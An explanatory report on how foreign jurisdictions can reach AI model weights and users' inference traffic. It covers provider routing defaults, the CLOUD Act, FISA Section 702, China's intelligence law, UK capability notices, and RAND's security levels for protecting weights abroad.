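# Protecting AI model weights and inference traffic across foreign jurisdictions

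## Model weights, inference traffic and the states they pass through

AI companies run their models in data centers around the world, so a user's question may be answered by a machine in another country. This puts two kinds of valuable data within reach of foreign governments. One is the company's model weights, the numbers that make up the model. The other is its users' inference traffic, which consists of the prompts, files and answers that pass between them and the running model. A government may be able to reach only one of them.

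### Model weights and the loss of a copy

Model weights are numbers that training adjusts repeatedly until the model's outputs fit its examples. The weights then stay fixed, and running the model, called inference, means using them to compute an answer from the user's input. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), contrasts weights with research know-how, which sits in code, messages and people's heads. Weights are a discrete digital artifact, so a company can keep them on a few secured servers, but anyone who steals the files has the whole model.

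Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) warned that stolen weights would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". This is because many of a company's controls, such as account bans, usage logs and prompt filters, work on its own servers and don't apply to a stolen copy. Training also builds some safeguards into the weights, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards on released models as relatively easy to remove.

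A company cannot revoke stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password, because the copy works without any further contact with the company. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody can roll back all existing copies once weights are available for public download. That statement concerns models that developers publish on purpose. Theft is a narrower case, because a thief may keep the copy secret and police might even seize the disk. But the owner can never confirm that no other copy exists, so it has to treat the loss as permanent. The same report estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks, so a stolen model would lose much of its commercial edge fairly soon, though it could be used for harm for longer.

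The size of a copy is the number of weights (also called parameters) multiplied by the storage each one takes. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up one terabyte. The Chinese company Moonshot AI has published the weights of Kimi K3, a large model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* puts the model at 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at four bits (half a byte) each, which comes to 1.4 terabytes. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the actual download at 1.56 terabytes, slightly larger because the format also stores scaling factors.

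Files of that size fit on a single drive. The largest consumer solid-state drives hold 8 terabytes, according to TechRadar's *Kioxia unveils 246TB SSD behemoth*, enough for five copies of Kimi K3. The largest data-center drive that HotHardware found on sale holds about 245 terabytes, enough for more than 150 copies.

Running a copy of the weights requires accelerators with enough memory to hold it. Accelerators are the specialized chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), that do the arithmetic. For example, a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 chips can run Kimi K3. A government or a large company can get such machines far more easily than a lone thief can, which is one reason states matter so much in protecting weights.

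### What inference traffic contains

OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* defines customer content as what users put into the service and receive from it, such as prompts, files and model outputs. Inference traffic consists mainly of this content. In a hospital, it might be a discharge letter that a doctor wants summarized, and the summary. OpenAI handles the accompanying account details, billing records and usage statistics under separate, looser rules.

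An eavesdropper who reads inference traffic learns about the user but does not obtain the weights, because the computation happens on the provider's machine and only the answer leaves it. The model's owner may lose reputation or face legal claims, but it keeps sole control of the model. Distillation is a partial exception, because someone who collects a very large number of answers can use them to train an imitation of the model. An ordinary customer account is a simpler way to collect those answers than a tapped cable.

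Neither prompts nor weights can be recalled once exposed. A stranger who reads a diagnosis in a prompt, for example, will still know it after the leak is closed. But the harm from exposed prompts is limited to the people and secrets they mention, whereas anyone who obtains the weights can keep using the model to produce new output.

### A German hospital and four states

A hospital in Germany might use a US company's model that runs in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) on a cluster, a large group of linked accelerators. The hospital's traffic might cross another state on the way to the cluster.

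The UAE is the host state, where the servers are located. Its police can enter the building, and its courts can give orders to the staff inside. The third state is a transit state, which traffic crosses between user and server. It can access cables and network equipment, but no server on its soil holds the hospital's data. The United States is the provider's home state, whose law governs the company that controls the service, wherever the servers are. Germany has authority over the hospital and what it may send abroad.

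A state's role depends on the request. For an American user whose prompt runs in Virginia, the host state and home state are the same. If a server in the third state decrypts the traffic before passing it on, that state becomes a host state for this step, because readable data is now on its territory. The company that builds a site and the company that provides a service there can also answer to different governments. For example, the Emirati firm G42 is building the UAE-US AI campus in Abu Dhabi and will operate it with American partners.

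The hospital is hypothetical, but clusters of this kind exist. In November 2025, Microsoft reported that it was using GPUs in the UAE to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. It had computing power there equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, and US export licenses for the equivalent of 60,400 more.

Section 393 of the fifth book of Germany's Social Code allows cloud services to process health data only in Germany, elsewhere in the EU, or in a country covered by an adequacy decision, according to heise online's *Consultants*. An adequacy decision is a finding by the European Commission that a country protects personal data well enough. Without one for the UAE, the hospital could lawfully send only text that contains no patient data there. Patient records might still arrive by mistake, because a request can leave Europe if nobody changes a default setting.

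### The path of one request

Security engineers sort data by what is happening to it. Data at rest sits in storage, data in transit moves over a network, and data in use is being processed. A single request from the hospital passes through all three states.

1. A doctor attaches a discharge letter to a prompt. The letter is at rest on the hospital's disk. The doctor's computer encrypts the request with TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web pages, and sends it off.
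2. The request is now in transit. It passes through the hospital's network, a German internet provider, and the cables and exchange points of the third state. Operators along the way carry encrypted bytes, though they can see where the bytes are going, how many there are and when they pass.
3. At the provider's edge a server ends the TLS connection and decrypts the request. This server may belong to a contractor and may stand in a different country from the accelerators. OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare for this step and commits to decrypting inside the selected region for requests to its US and European addresses. Its developer documentation makes no such commitment for its UAE address.
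4. Ordinary processors extract the text from the letter and choose a cluster, and the prompt enters the memory of the accelerators. It is now in use. A standard chip needs readable numbers to compute with, so the encryption that protected the request on the cable gives no protection here.
5. The answer returns by the same stages. Copies may stay behind, and these are at rest again. By default OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and they can include prompts and answers. It may also store encrypted intermediate results on the GPU machines for up to 24 hours, so that the model need not process the same text twice.

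A provider can also forward the request from one of its data centers to another, adding a leg to the route. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, encrypts such traffic and keeps it on its own network, off the public internet. A private network changes who operates the cables, but they still cross some transit state's territory.

Weights pass through the same three states as inference traffic, but for different lengths of time. They are in transit when the company first copies a model to the UAE, at rest on the cluster's storage, and in use while the model serves customers. A prompt may spend only seconds in an accelerator's memory, but the weights stay there for as long as the service runs, so anyone with access to the building has much more time to try to extract them.

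### Why companies serve models from abroad

Speed is the usual explanation for running inference overseas. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that inference is sensitive to delay, so placing it near users improves performance and lowers bandwidth costs, while training depends much less on location. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), on the Abu Dhabi campus, stresses that nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE.

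Light in glass fiber covers about 200,000 kilometers per second, so those 3,200 kilometers add at least 16 milliseconds each way. That delay matters for live speech but hardly matters for a written answer that takes several seconds to generate. Germany is more than 4,000 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, so a European cluster would serve the hospital faster. If the hospital's prompts go to the Gulf, the more likely reason is that accelerators were available there.

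Companies put accelerators abroad for energy and money. Brookings reports that connecting to the power grid can take years in parts of the United States, and some counties have suspended data center construction. Gulf states offer cheap energy, permissive rules on building sites and state investment funds willing to pay. Local law can also be a reason to build abroad, since some countries require companies to keep certain data within their borders.

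Data centers abroad are also exposed to the host state's conflicts. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two AWS data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and AWS's services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. UAE officials now expect to spread most of the planned five-gigawatt campus over several sites, some perhaps underground. Construction of the first phase continues, with its first 200 megawatts due in 2026.

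### Where providers send requests by default

Most customers never choose the country where a model processes their requests. Anthropic's *Data residency* describes a setting called `inference_geo`, which developers can apply to each request or to a whole workspace. The default, "global", lets the model run in any available geography, and the only alternative is "us". Anthropic's *Where are your servers located?* states that commercial customers' traffic may by default go to the US and selected countries in Europe, Asia and Australia, while stored data stays in the US. The other large providers have similar defaults.

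| Service | Where a request may run without a restriction | Restrictions on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, developer platform | Any available geography | US only |
| OpenAI, developer platform | Anywhere, for projects set to "global" | US, Europe or UAE |
| Microsoft Foundry | Any Azure region, for "global" deployments | A multi-country zone or a single region |
| AWS Bedrock | Any commercial region, for "global" profiles | A geography such as the US or EU |

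Microsoft suggests its Global Standard option as a starting point for most workloads, and global deployments receive new models first. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* explains that a global request can reach regions the customer has never enabled in its account.

Global routing is also cheaper. Anthropic charges 1.1 times the standard rate for US-only inference on its recent models. OpenAI adds 10 percent for regional service on models released since March 2026, and AWS charges about 10 percent less for global routing than for routing within a geography. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* explains that global endpoints send requests to regions with spare capacity. Providers lose that flexibility when a customer, such as a hospital, requires its prompts to stay in one place.

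Separate settings control where data is stored and where it is processed, and customers can easily confuse the two. Under Microsoft's global deployments, stored data stays in the geography the customer chose, but prompts may be processed in any region where Microsoft offers the model. OpenAI lets customers store content in ten regions but can restrict processing to the chosen region in only three of them (the US, Europe and the UAE). A British or Japanese customer of OpenAI can therefore store its files at home and still have them processed abroad.

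Lists of processing regions also show where weights are, because a model can run only where a copy of it exists. For chat requests processed in the UAE, OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2, and customers need extra approval to choose the region. The list does not include OpenAI's newer GPT-6 models.

If the German hospital buys directly from Anthropic, it can keep its prompts out of the Gulf only by pinning them to the United States, the provider's home state. To keep them in Europe, it has to use the same model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft and select a European endpoint. On AWS, it can check afterwards which region processed each rerouted request, because the log records it.

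## Which state can order whom to hand over data

An AWS log can show a hospital where a model processed its prompt, but not which governments can demand a copy of the prompt. A state may order the data center, the company that runs the service or an employee who can log in to hand over data or help obtain it, and these can be in different countries. This kind of legal demand is called compelled access. The company retrieves the data itself, whereas in interception the state collects data as it crosses a network. The law often forbids the company from telling its customer about the order.

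### Power over servers, companies and people

Police with a court order can enter a data center in their own country and take the drives, whoever owns them. This territorial power is limited because encrypted drives are of little use without the keys, and whoever has the keys may be abroad.

A state can order a company to hand over data, wherever the data is stored, if the company is based in the country or has a branch or customers there. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which began to apply in August 2026, works this way. Authorities in one member state can order a provider to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. The regulation also covers foreign companies that offer services in the EU, even if the data is elsewhere. It was written with communication and storage services in mind, so it is debatable whether it covers AI chatbots.

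A state can also put pressure on people within its reach. In March 2016, Brazilian police arrested Diego Dzodan, Facebook's vice president for Latin America, because WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, had not produced messages for a drug investigation. WhatsApp said it could not provide information it did not have. A judge released Dzodan the next day. Arresting an administrator who can log in to an AI cluster would be more useful to a state, because the administrator could hand over data.

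In the hospital example, a US company's model runs in the UAE for a German customer. At least five governments could order someone to hand over data.

| State | Ground | Who can receive an order | What it could require |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE (host state) | Territory, people | The data center's operator and local staff | Open the building, surrender drives, copy data they can reach |
| United States (home state) | Company | The AI company and any US cloud provider it uses | Retrieve stored prompts from the UAE |
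| Germany | Territory, company | The hospital, and the AI company as a seller in the EU | Produce records, or stop sending them abroad |
| Transit state | Territory | Network operators on its soil | Copy the encrypted traffic that passes |
| Any state where an administrator lives or travels | People | That employee | Use or reveal login credentials |

An order for stored prompts succeeds only if someone still has a copy, and a provider may not have one after its logs expire.

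### The Microsoft Ireland dispute

In December 2013 a US judge issued a warrant for the contents of an email account in a drug case. Microsoft handed over the account details it had in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which it kept on a server in Dublin. It argued that a US warrant had no force in Ireland and that investigators should ask the Irish authorities for help. The Justice Department replied that Microsoft's employees could retrieve the emails from the United States, so no search would take place in Ireland.

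A federal appeals court sided with Microsoft in July 2016. It found no sign that Congress had meant warrants under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, including the one Microsoft challenged, to apply abroad. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but before it ruled, Congress changed the law with the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act), enacted on 23 March 2018. Investigators obtained a new warrant under that act, and the Supreme Court declared the dispute moot.

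The Act requires providers to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States. Investigators gained no new kind of search and still need the same warrants and orders, but a provider can no longer refuse because the server is abroad.

### A CLOUD Act demand step by step

Suppose US investigators suspect a doctor at the German hospital of selling forged prescriptions to Americans, and want to read his prompts.

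1. The investigators apply for a warrant. A judge has to find probable cause that the account contains evidence of a crime. Basic details such as the account holder's name require less.
2. They serve the warrant on a provider that US courts can reach. The law covers communication services and "remote computing services", which store or process data for the public. An AI service that processes prompts fits the second description fairly well. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known US warrant for ChatGPT user data, in a child abuse investigation, and OpenAI complied.
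3. The provider works out what it has in its possession, custody or control. Control means a legal right to obtain the data or, for some courts, the practical ability to do so. A US parent company will usually control what its foreign subsidiary stores. A landlord in Abu Dhabi who only supplies power and cooling has no such control over the prompts.
4. The provider may object. The Act gives it 14 days to ask a court to cancel or narrow the demand if the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident and disclosure risks breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. The court then weighs the interests of both countries.
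5. If the objection fails, the provider's staff copy the prompts and hand them over. Nobody has to ask the UAE or Germany for permission.

A foreign government qualifies only if it has an executive agreement with the United States under the Act and gives providers similar rights to object. The first two agreements, with the United Kingdom and Australia, took effect in October 2022 and January 2024. If no agreement covers Germany or the UAE, the provider would have to rely on comity, an older and much less certain defense under which judges may consider a foreign state's interests.

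Executive agreements also let foreign authorities order data directly from American providers. US law normally stops these providers from giving the content of messages directly to foreign police, but an agreement removes that restriction for serious crimes, as long as the order doesn't target Americans or people in the United States. The US Justice Department told Congress in 2024 that Britain had sent American providers more than 20,000 requests in the first two years of its agreement, nearly all of them for interception. US authorities had sent 63 to British providers.

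Figures for AI services are much smaller. OpenAI reported 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and disclosed data on 132 accounts. These figures cover all governments and don't show how many requests concerned data outside the United States.

### Section 702 and foreign intelligence

The CLOUD Act serves criminal investigations. For foreign intelligence, US agencies have relied on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which requires neither suspicion of a crime nor a court order for each person. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the procedure. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write rules for choosing targets and handling what the agencies collect. A special court reviews the rules and can approve them for up to a year. The government then sends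 directives to communications providers, which must help it collect the communications of foreigners it reasonably believes to be abroad.

The hospital's doctors are foreigners abroad, but an agency can target them only if it is also seeking foreign intelligence. An ordinary patient's discharge letter has little intelligence value, while a defense minister's might have a great deal.

In April 2024, Congress expanded the range of companies that must help. The change followed a ruling that one company, which The New York Times identified as a data center operator, did not count as a provider. The definition now includes other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels and restaurants. Goitein (2026), a Brennan Center critic of the program, told Congress that the change covers "a dizzying range" of US companies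 and organizations. A directive could therefore go to the company that runs an AI service's servers as well as to the company that offers the chatbot.

Section 702 has no provision like the one in the CLOUD Act that expressly covers data stored abroad. The Congressional Research Service describes Section 702 as a domestic program in which agencies collect foreigners' communications with the help of US providers. The government's power to make an American company retrieve a prompt from a server in Abu Dhabi is therefore less clear under a Section 702 directive than under a warrant.

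FISA Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues because existing directives remain binding until they expire, and the court reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March. The Brennan Center puts the end date at 17 March 2027, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Providers can still challenge a directive in the special court, which can hold them in contempt if they defy its orders. McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that advocates on all sides expect such challenges to fail. Once the approval runs out, agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

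Members of both parties want to restore Section 702 before the new Congress takes over in January, but as of 18 November lawmakers had not decided whether to include it in the annual defense bill. Civil liberties groups want the government to obtain a warrant before it searches the collected data for Americans' communications, but that requirement would not protect a German patient.

ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, estimated that the number of targets rose to 349,823 in 2025. The figure excludes people whose messages the agencies collected because they were in contact with a target, and it does not show how many targets used AI services.

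### China's National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law (2017, amended 2018) requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep its secrets. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request the help they need from them. Anyone who obstructs the agencies' work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

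Neither article requires a judge's approval or limits requests to certain kinds of data. Article 7 also applies to citizens without mentioning where they live, so on its face it covers a Chinese engineer at a foreign company's data center. Beijing's ability to enforce it there would depend more on the engineer's ties to China than on the article's wording.

Lawyers disagree about how much the text of the law matters. The firm Zhong Lun, in an opinion for the equipment maker Huawei, argued that Chinese law does not authorize the government to order companies to plant back doors. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that Chinese courts do not restrain the security agencies in practice, whatever the law authorizes. China's foreign ministry maintains that the government has never asked companies to collect data abroad in breach of local law. For a customer deciding whom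 to trust, Clarke's objection seems stronger, since a legal limit helps only if someone can enforce it, but it is not evidence that any particular company has handed over data. China publishes no count of its requests for data, and no order under Article 7 to an AI company is public.

The law matters to the hospital if a Chinese company runs the model, because that company receives the prompts. It matters much less if the hospital downloads a Chinese model such as Kimi K3 and runs it on its own machines, because Moonshot AI, which made the model, would have no prompts to hand over.

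### British capability notices and Apple's encrypted backups

Section 253 of the UK's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets the Home Secretary give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice. The notice requires the company to maintain the ability to help with later warrants, but does not itself require the company to hand over data. It can include a duty to remove encryption applied by the company or on its behalf.

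Before giving the notice, the Home Secretary must consult the company, take account of feasibility and cost, and consider the notice necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner must also approve it. The notice can require companies abroad to act abroad. A company needs permission to reveal that it has received a notice, and a notice expires after two years unless the government renews it or adds requirements, under section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*. British courts can enforce a notice against a company abroad only if the notice relates to certain powers, chiefly interception and access to communications records.

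The best-known notice went to Apple, whose Advanced Data Protection option keeps the keys to most iCloud data, including backups, on the user's own devices. Apple cannot read that data, even to comply with a warrant. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had ordered Apple to provide access. Apple withdrew the option from British users the same month, saying it had never built a back door or master key and never would.

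Governments then disputed the demand's geographical reach. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* reported that a court filing indicated the order would cover iCloud customers worldwide. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Constantin's *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (2026) reported that Britain made a narrower demand in September, aimed only at British users, and that Apple brought a new challenge in July 2026.

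On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases, confirmed that Apple had received a technical capability notice. The judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), had to decide whether confirming this would harm national security. According to anoni.net's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), they inferred that the government had authorized the press briefings about the notice, so official confirmation would add little to what adversaries already knew. They kept the contents secret and did not decide whether the notice is lawful, which the parties expect to be heard in the first half of 2027.

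Apple questions whether the Act can be used to regulate a company's privacy features at all. A government spokesperson replied that Apple has helped investigators for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The two positions are hard to reconcile because, if only the user has the keys, Apple can preserve that ability only by changing the design or withdrawing the feature.

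The outcome matters to AI companies that want to build services whose prompts they cannot read. The Act's definition of a telecommunications operator is broad and could well include them, although no notice to an AI company is public. Britain doesn't publish how many notices it has given. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* (2025) reports just under 360,000 authorizations in 2023, but that total covers all investigatory powers and mostly concerns other kinds of request.

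### Data in France and an email account in The Hague

Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, told French senators under oath on 10 June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's explicit consent, the trade publication PPC Land reported. He added that such a transfer had never happened. The senators, who were holding an inquiry into public procurement, were questioning him about a claim companies often make, that storing data locally protects it from foreign governments.

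Carniaux also told the senators that Microsoft resists requests it considers unfounded but provides the data if a valid order compels it to, according to ActuIA, a French news site on AI. His testimony confirmed how the CLOUD Act works but did not reveal a transfer. AWS states that since it began counting in 2020, no request has led it to disclose to the US government any content that business or government customers store outside the United States. If both companies are right, such disclosures are rare for large organizations. Customers still have no guarantee, because the companies could not refuse a valid order.

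The United States can also use sanctions to forbid American companies to provide services to a named person. In February 2025 it sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It acknowledged being in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official being disconnected. Both versions can be true, since the official could lose his account while the court remained a customer. It is not public who switched off the account. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German product.

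No one is known to have handed over Khan's emails, so the episode is poor evidence about compelled access. It does show that a provider's home state may be able to cut off a service in Europe without touching a European server. A hospital that depends on an American model faces the same risk wherever the model runs.

In all these disputes, the choice of location gave another government power over the data, but the provider's home state kept its own. Moving the hospital's prompts from Abu Dhabi to Frankfurt would take them out of the UAE's reach, but the US company would still have to answer an American warrant. To avoid that, the hospital would need a provider outside US jurisdiction or encryption keys that only it holds.

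### Whether these powers reach model weights

Legislators wrote most of these laws with messages and customer records in mind. The CLOUD Act covers the contents of communications and information about customers, and an AI company's own weights are neither. But many AI companies rent their servers, which makes them customers of a cloud provider, and a warrant served on that provider might cover the weights they store there. Such a warrant might also cover a model that the hospital has adapted with its own data and stored in the cloud.

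US prosecutors can seek an American company's weights more directly, through a grand jury subpoena for the company's own files. US courts have long enforced such subpoenas for records held abroad. Section 702 is poorly suited to obtaining these weights because it cannot be used to target a US company. A foreign developer that stores its weights with an American provider has less protection.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act has a separate warrant for equipment interference, or official hacking, which can authorize the collection of communications and "any other information" from a device. That wording covers model weights stored on the device, if the government can show the required grounds, such as national security. China's Article 7 doesn't restrict the type of data.

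The host state may not need any of these laws to obtain the data. A court that can seize a drive as evidence can do so whether it contains invoices or a model. Brookings lists weights among the valuable assets in overseas AI data centers and warns that host governments, even close allies, may have the power to compel disclosure or make companies change their operations. It leaves a comparison of those powers across countries to later papers.

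The EU's AI Act creates a power specifically for AI models. Article 92 lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An interface lets officials test the model without receiving a copy. Article 92 doesn't mention weights, and a company could argue that an evaluation rarely needs them.

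There is no public case of a government using any of these powers to obtain the weights of a leading AI model. The closest American precedents are orders to delete models. In 2021, for example, the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures.

The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no such order exists. Britain refused for almost two years to confirm the Apple notice, even after newspapers had described it.

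## Copies of model weights in overseas data centers

A court order is only one way an AI company can lose control of model weights it keeps abroad. A spy may copy them unnoticed, a technician may alter them, or a war may cut the company off from the machines that hold them. A measure that prevents one of these harms may not prevent another.

### Theft, seizure, tampering and loss of access

In covert theft, someone copies the weights without the company's knowledge. In seizure or compelled disclosure, a state takes the machines or orders someone to hand over the files. Tampering changes the weights or the software that runs them so that the model behaves differently. Loss of access leaves the weights intact but stops the company from using them.

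| Harm | Who could cause it abroad | Can the company reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Covert theft | The host state's spies, the local operator's staff, the company's own insiders, a third state's hackers | No, because the thief can make further copies |
| Seizure or compelled disclosure | Mainly the host state, acting through the operator or local staff, or an invading army | Partly. It may recover the machines but not a readable copy |
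| Tampering | The host state, the operator, an insider or a third state, if they can change the files or supply parts | Yes for the weights, once someone notices. No for answers the model has already given |
| Loss of access | The host state, the operator in a dispute, an insider who sabotages the site, or a third state that attacks it | Usually, if the company has another copy and spare accelerators |

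After an open seizure, the company knows what happened and can stop sending newer models to the site. But if the order forbids local staff to tell anyone, headquarters may know no more than it would after a theft. How much the state gains depends on whether it also gets the keys or a technician who can log in.

Tampering is hard to spot because the service keeps running. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) warned that covert sabotage might degrade a model's performance only gradually. She was discussing states racing to automate AI research, but someone could also alter a customer-facing model, for example to make its advice on one subject slightly worse.

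A company can easily repair an altered copy of its weights abroad if it keeps a clean original at home. It can calculate a short digital fingerprint of each file and reload the weights if the fingerprints differ. A dishonest operator could report the original's fingerprint for an altered file, so the company also needs to trust the machine that does the calculation.

Cloud customers in the Gulf lost access in March 2026, when Iranian strikes damaged Amazon's data centers. An AI company in that position still has its weights at home, but its customers may lose service until it finds accelerators elsewhere. If soldiers occupy the building instead of bombing it, the company may also lose a copy of the weights to them.

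### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of weight security use a scale from RAND's 2024 report on the subject, which draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 methods of attack. The scale runs from security level 1 (SL1) to SL5, and each level specifies the attackers that a system should withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
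| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Encrypted storage on servers only, with monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | A few central storage locations, and two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which can carry out more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, confidential computing and four independent layers |
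| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, and eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-equipped states. RAND judged that no company could reach SL5 in 2024 and that reaching that level would probably require help from national security agencies.

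RAND advises companies to keep few copies of their model weights and to store them centrally, because a thief can target the least secure copy. At RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3), several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must approve each transfer of the full weights to a new data center, and no more than 20 people should be able to make copies.

The report also suggests limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. One example limit, for researchers who run their own code on a model, is 400 kilobytes an hour. Copying one terabyte at that rate would take about 285 years. The limit works against a distant hacker or an engineer with a login, but not against someone who can carry the drives out and obtain the keys.

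Guards and locks matter as much as network limits. For SL3, RAND recommends that the AI company or a high-end security firm provide them, rather than the building's owner. A company that rents space from a local operator abroad would have to negotiate for the right to do this.

RAND's security levels cover only theft, so they are a poor guide to tampering and loss of access. Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers also assumes that a foreign government is trying to copy weights in secret. RAND warned that companies will find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power on their own soil. A data center abroad can face this problem because the host government can send police, change the law or pressure local staff. The same defenses may therefore protect weights much better in one country than in another.

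### Later standards and what laboratories report

Since 2024, security specialists have tried to turn Security Level 5 (SL5) into something a company can build. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI laboratories, data center operators and chip suppliers. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version of the group's standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May. They designed it to protect against attackers with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of public knowledge.

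SL5 designs confine each enclave that holds weights to a single facility and physically limit the bandwidth across its boundary. A company could in principle build such an enclave abroad, but building one in every country with customers would be expensive. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart left open whether a company could serve a model to customers at all under SL5.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level, partly because AI models will make less well-funded attackers more capable. If so, a site that could stop criminals in 2024 may no longer be able to, even with the same defenses.

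The US standards agency NIST takes a broader view than RAND. It is preparing lists of security controls for several kinds of AI system that cover weights and other components. The controls are meant to keep systems accurate and available as well as confidential, so they also address tampering and loss of access. NIST has also released a draft analysis of threats and security gaps in AI data centers, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

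For *AI Security Priorities* by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked possible projects by importance. They put a national policy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first, and tamper-resistant hardware for weights eighth. Three authors work for a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories, and they disclosed that some recommendations could bring it business. This conflict of interest gives less reason to doubt the top choice than the others, because only a government could carry out that policy.

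Laboratories rarely describe their security in terms of RAND's levels. In May 2025, Thiergart gave a personal estimate that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, that some might have begun work on SL4, and that others were well behind. The laboratories have had 18 months to improve since then.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that same month, it announced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Its policy covered attacks by criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not by states that specifically target the company or by the most sophisticated insiders. This is close to SL3, apart from the exclusion of those insiders.

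Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's scale directly, recommending SL2 for some dangerous capabilities and up to SL4 for models that could fully automate the company's AI research. These are targets for future models, so customers cannot use them to determine what level Google has reached. A company-wide policy also does not establish that a site in Abu Dhabi is as secure as one in Virginia.

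### The argument against foreign copies

The argument that each foreign copy raises the risk has five premises:

1. A thief needs only one full copy of the weights.
2. Each additional site brings more staff, suppliers and equipment through which a thief could reach a copy.
3. An attacker can choose the weakest site.
4. A site abroad is exposed to its host state, which has powers there that it lacks on the company's home soil.
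5. Nobody can revoke a stolen copy, so later improvements in security cannot repair the loss.

The risk of theft grows with the number of sites that hold copies of the weights. If a company has n sites, and thieves have an independent chance p of succeeding at each one in a year, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a hypothetical p of 1 percent, ten sites give about a 9.6 percent chance. If one of the ten is weaker, at 5 percent, the total rises to about 13.2 percent.

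Real sites are not independent, which weakens the second premise. Sites that run the same software share its flaws, so a thief who finds one flaw may be able to enter every site, and the tenth site adds less risk than the formula implies. Copies within one building are even less independent. A large service loads its weights onto many groups of accelerators, and someone who can reach one group can probably reach the next. The number of operators and governments with power over the weights is therefore a better guide to risk than the number of files.

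The fourth premise depends on the host's interests as well as its powers. A government that wants American chips and investment has much to lose if it is caught stealing a model. The UAE, for example, could lose its supply of accelerators. That threat is weaker if the theft would be hard to prove, or if the host values the model more than the partnership.

### Insiders at home, better sites abroad and older models

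Insiders can steal from American data centers too. Thiergart cites a Chinese engineer at Google who took more than 500 documents on chip design. But adding an overseas site still adds risk. After a theft, American police can arrest a suspect in the US, but abroad they need the host government's cooperation, which they are unlikely to get if that government ordered the theft.

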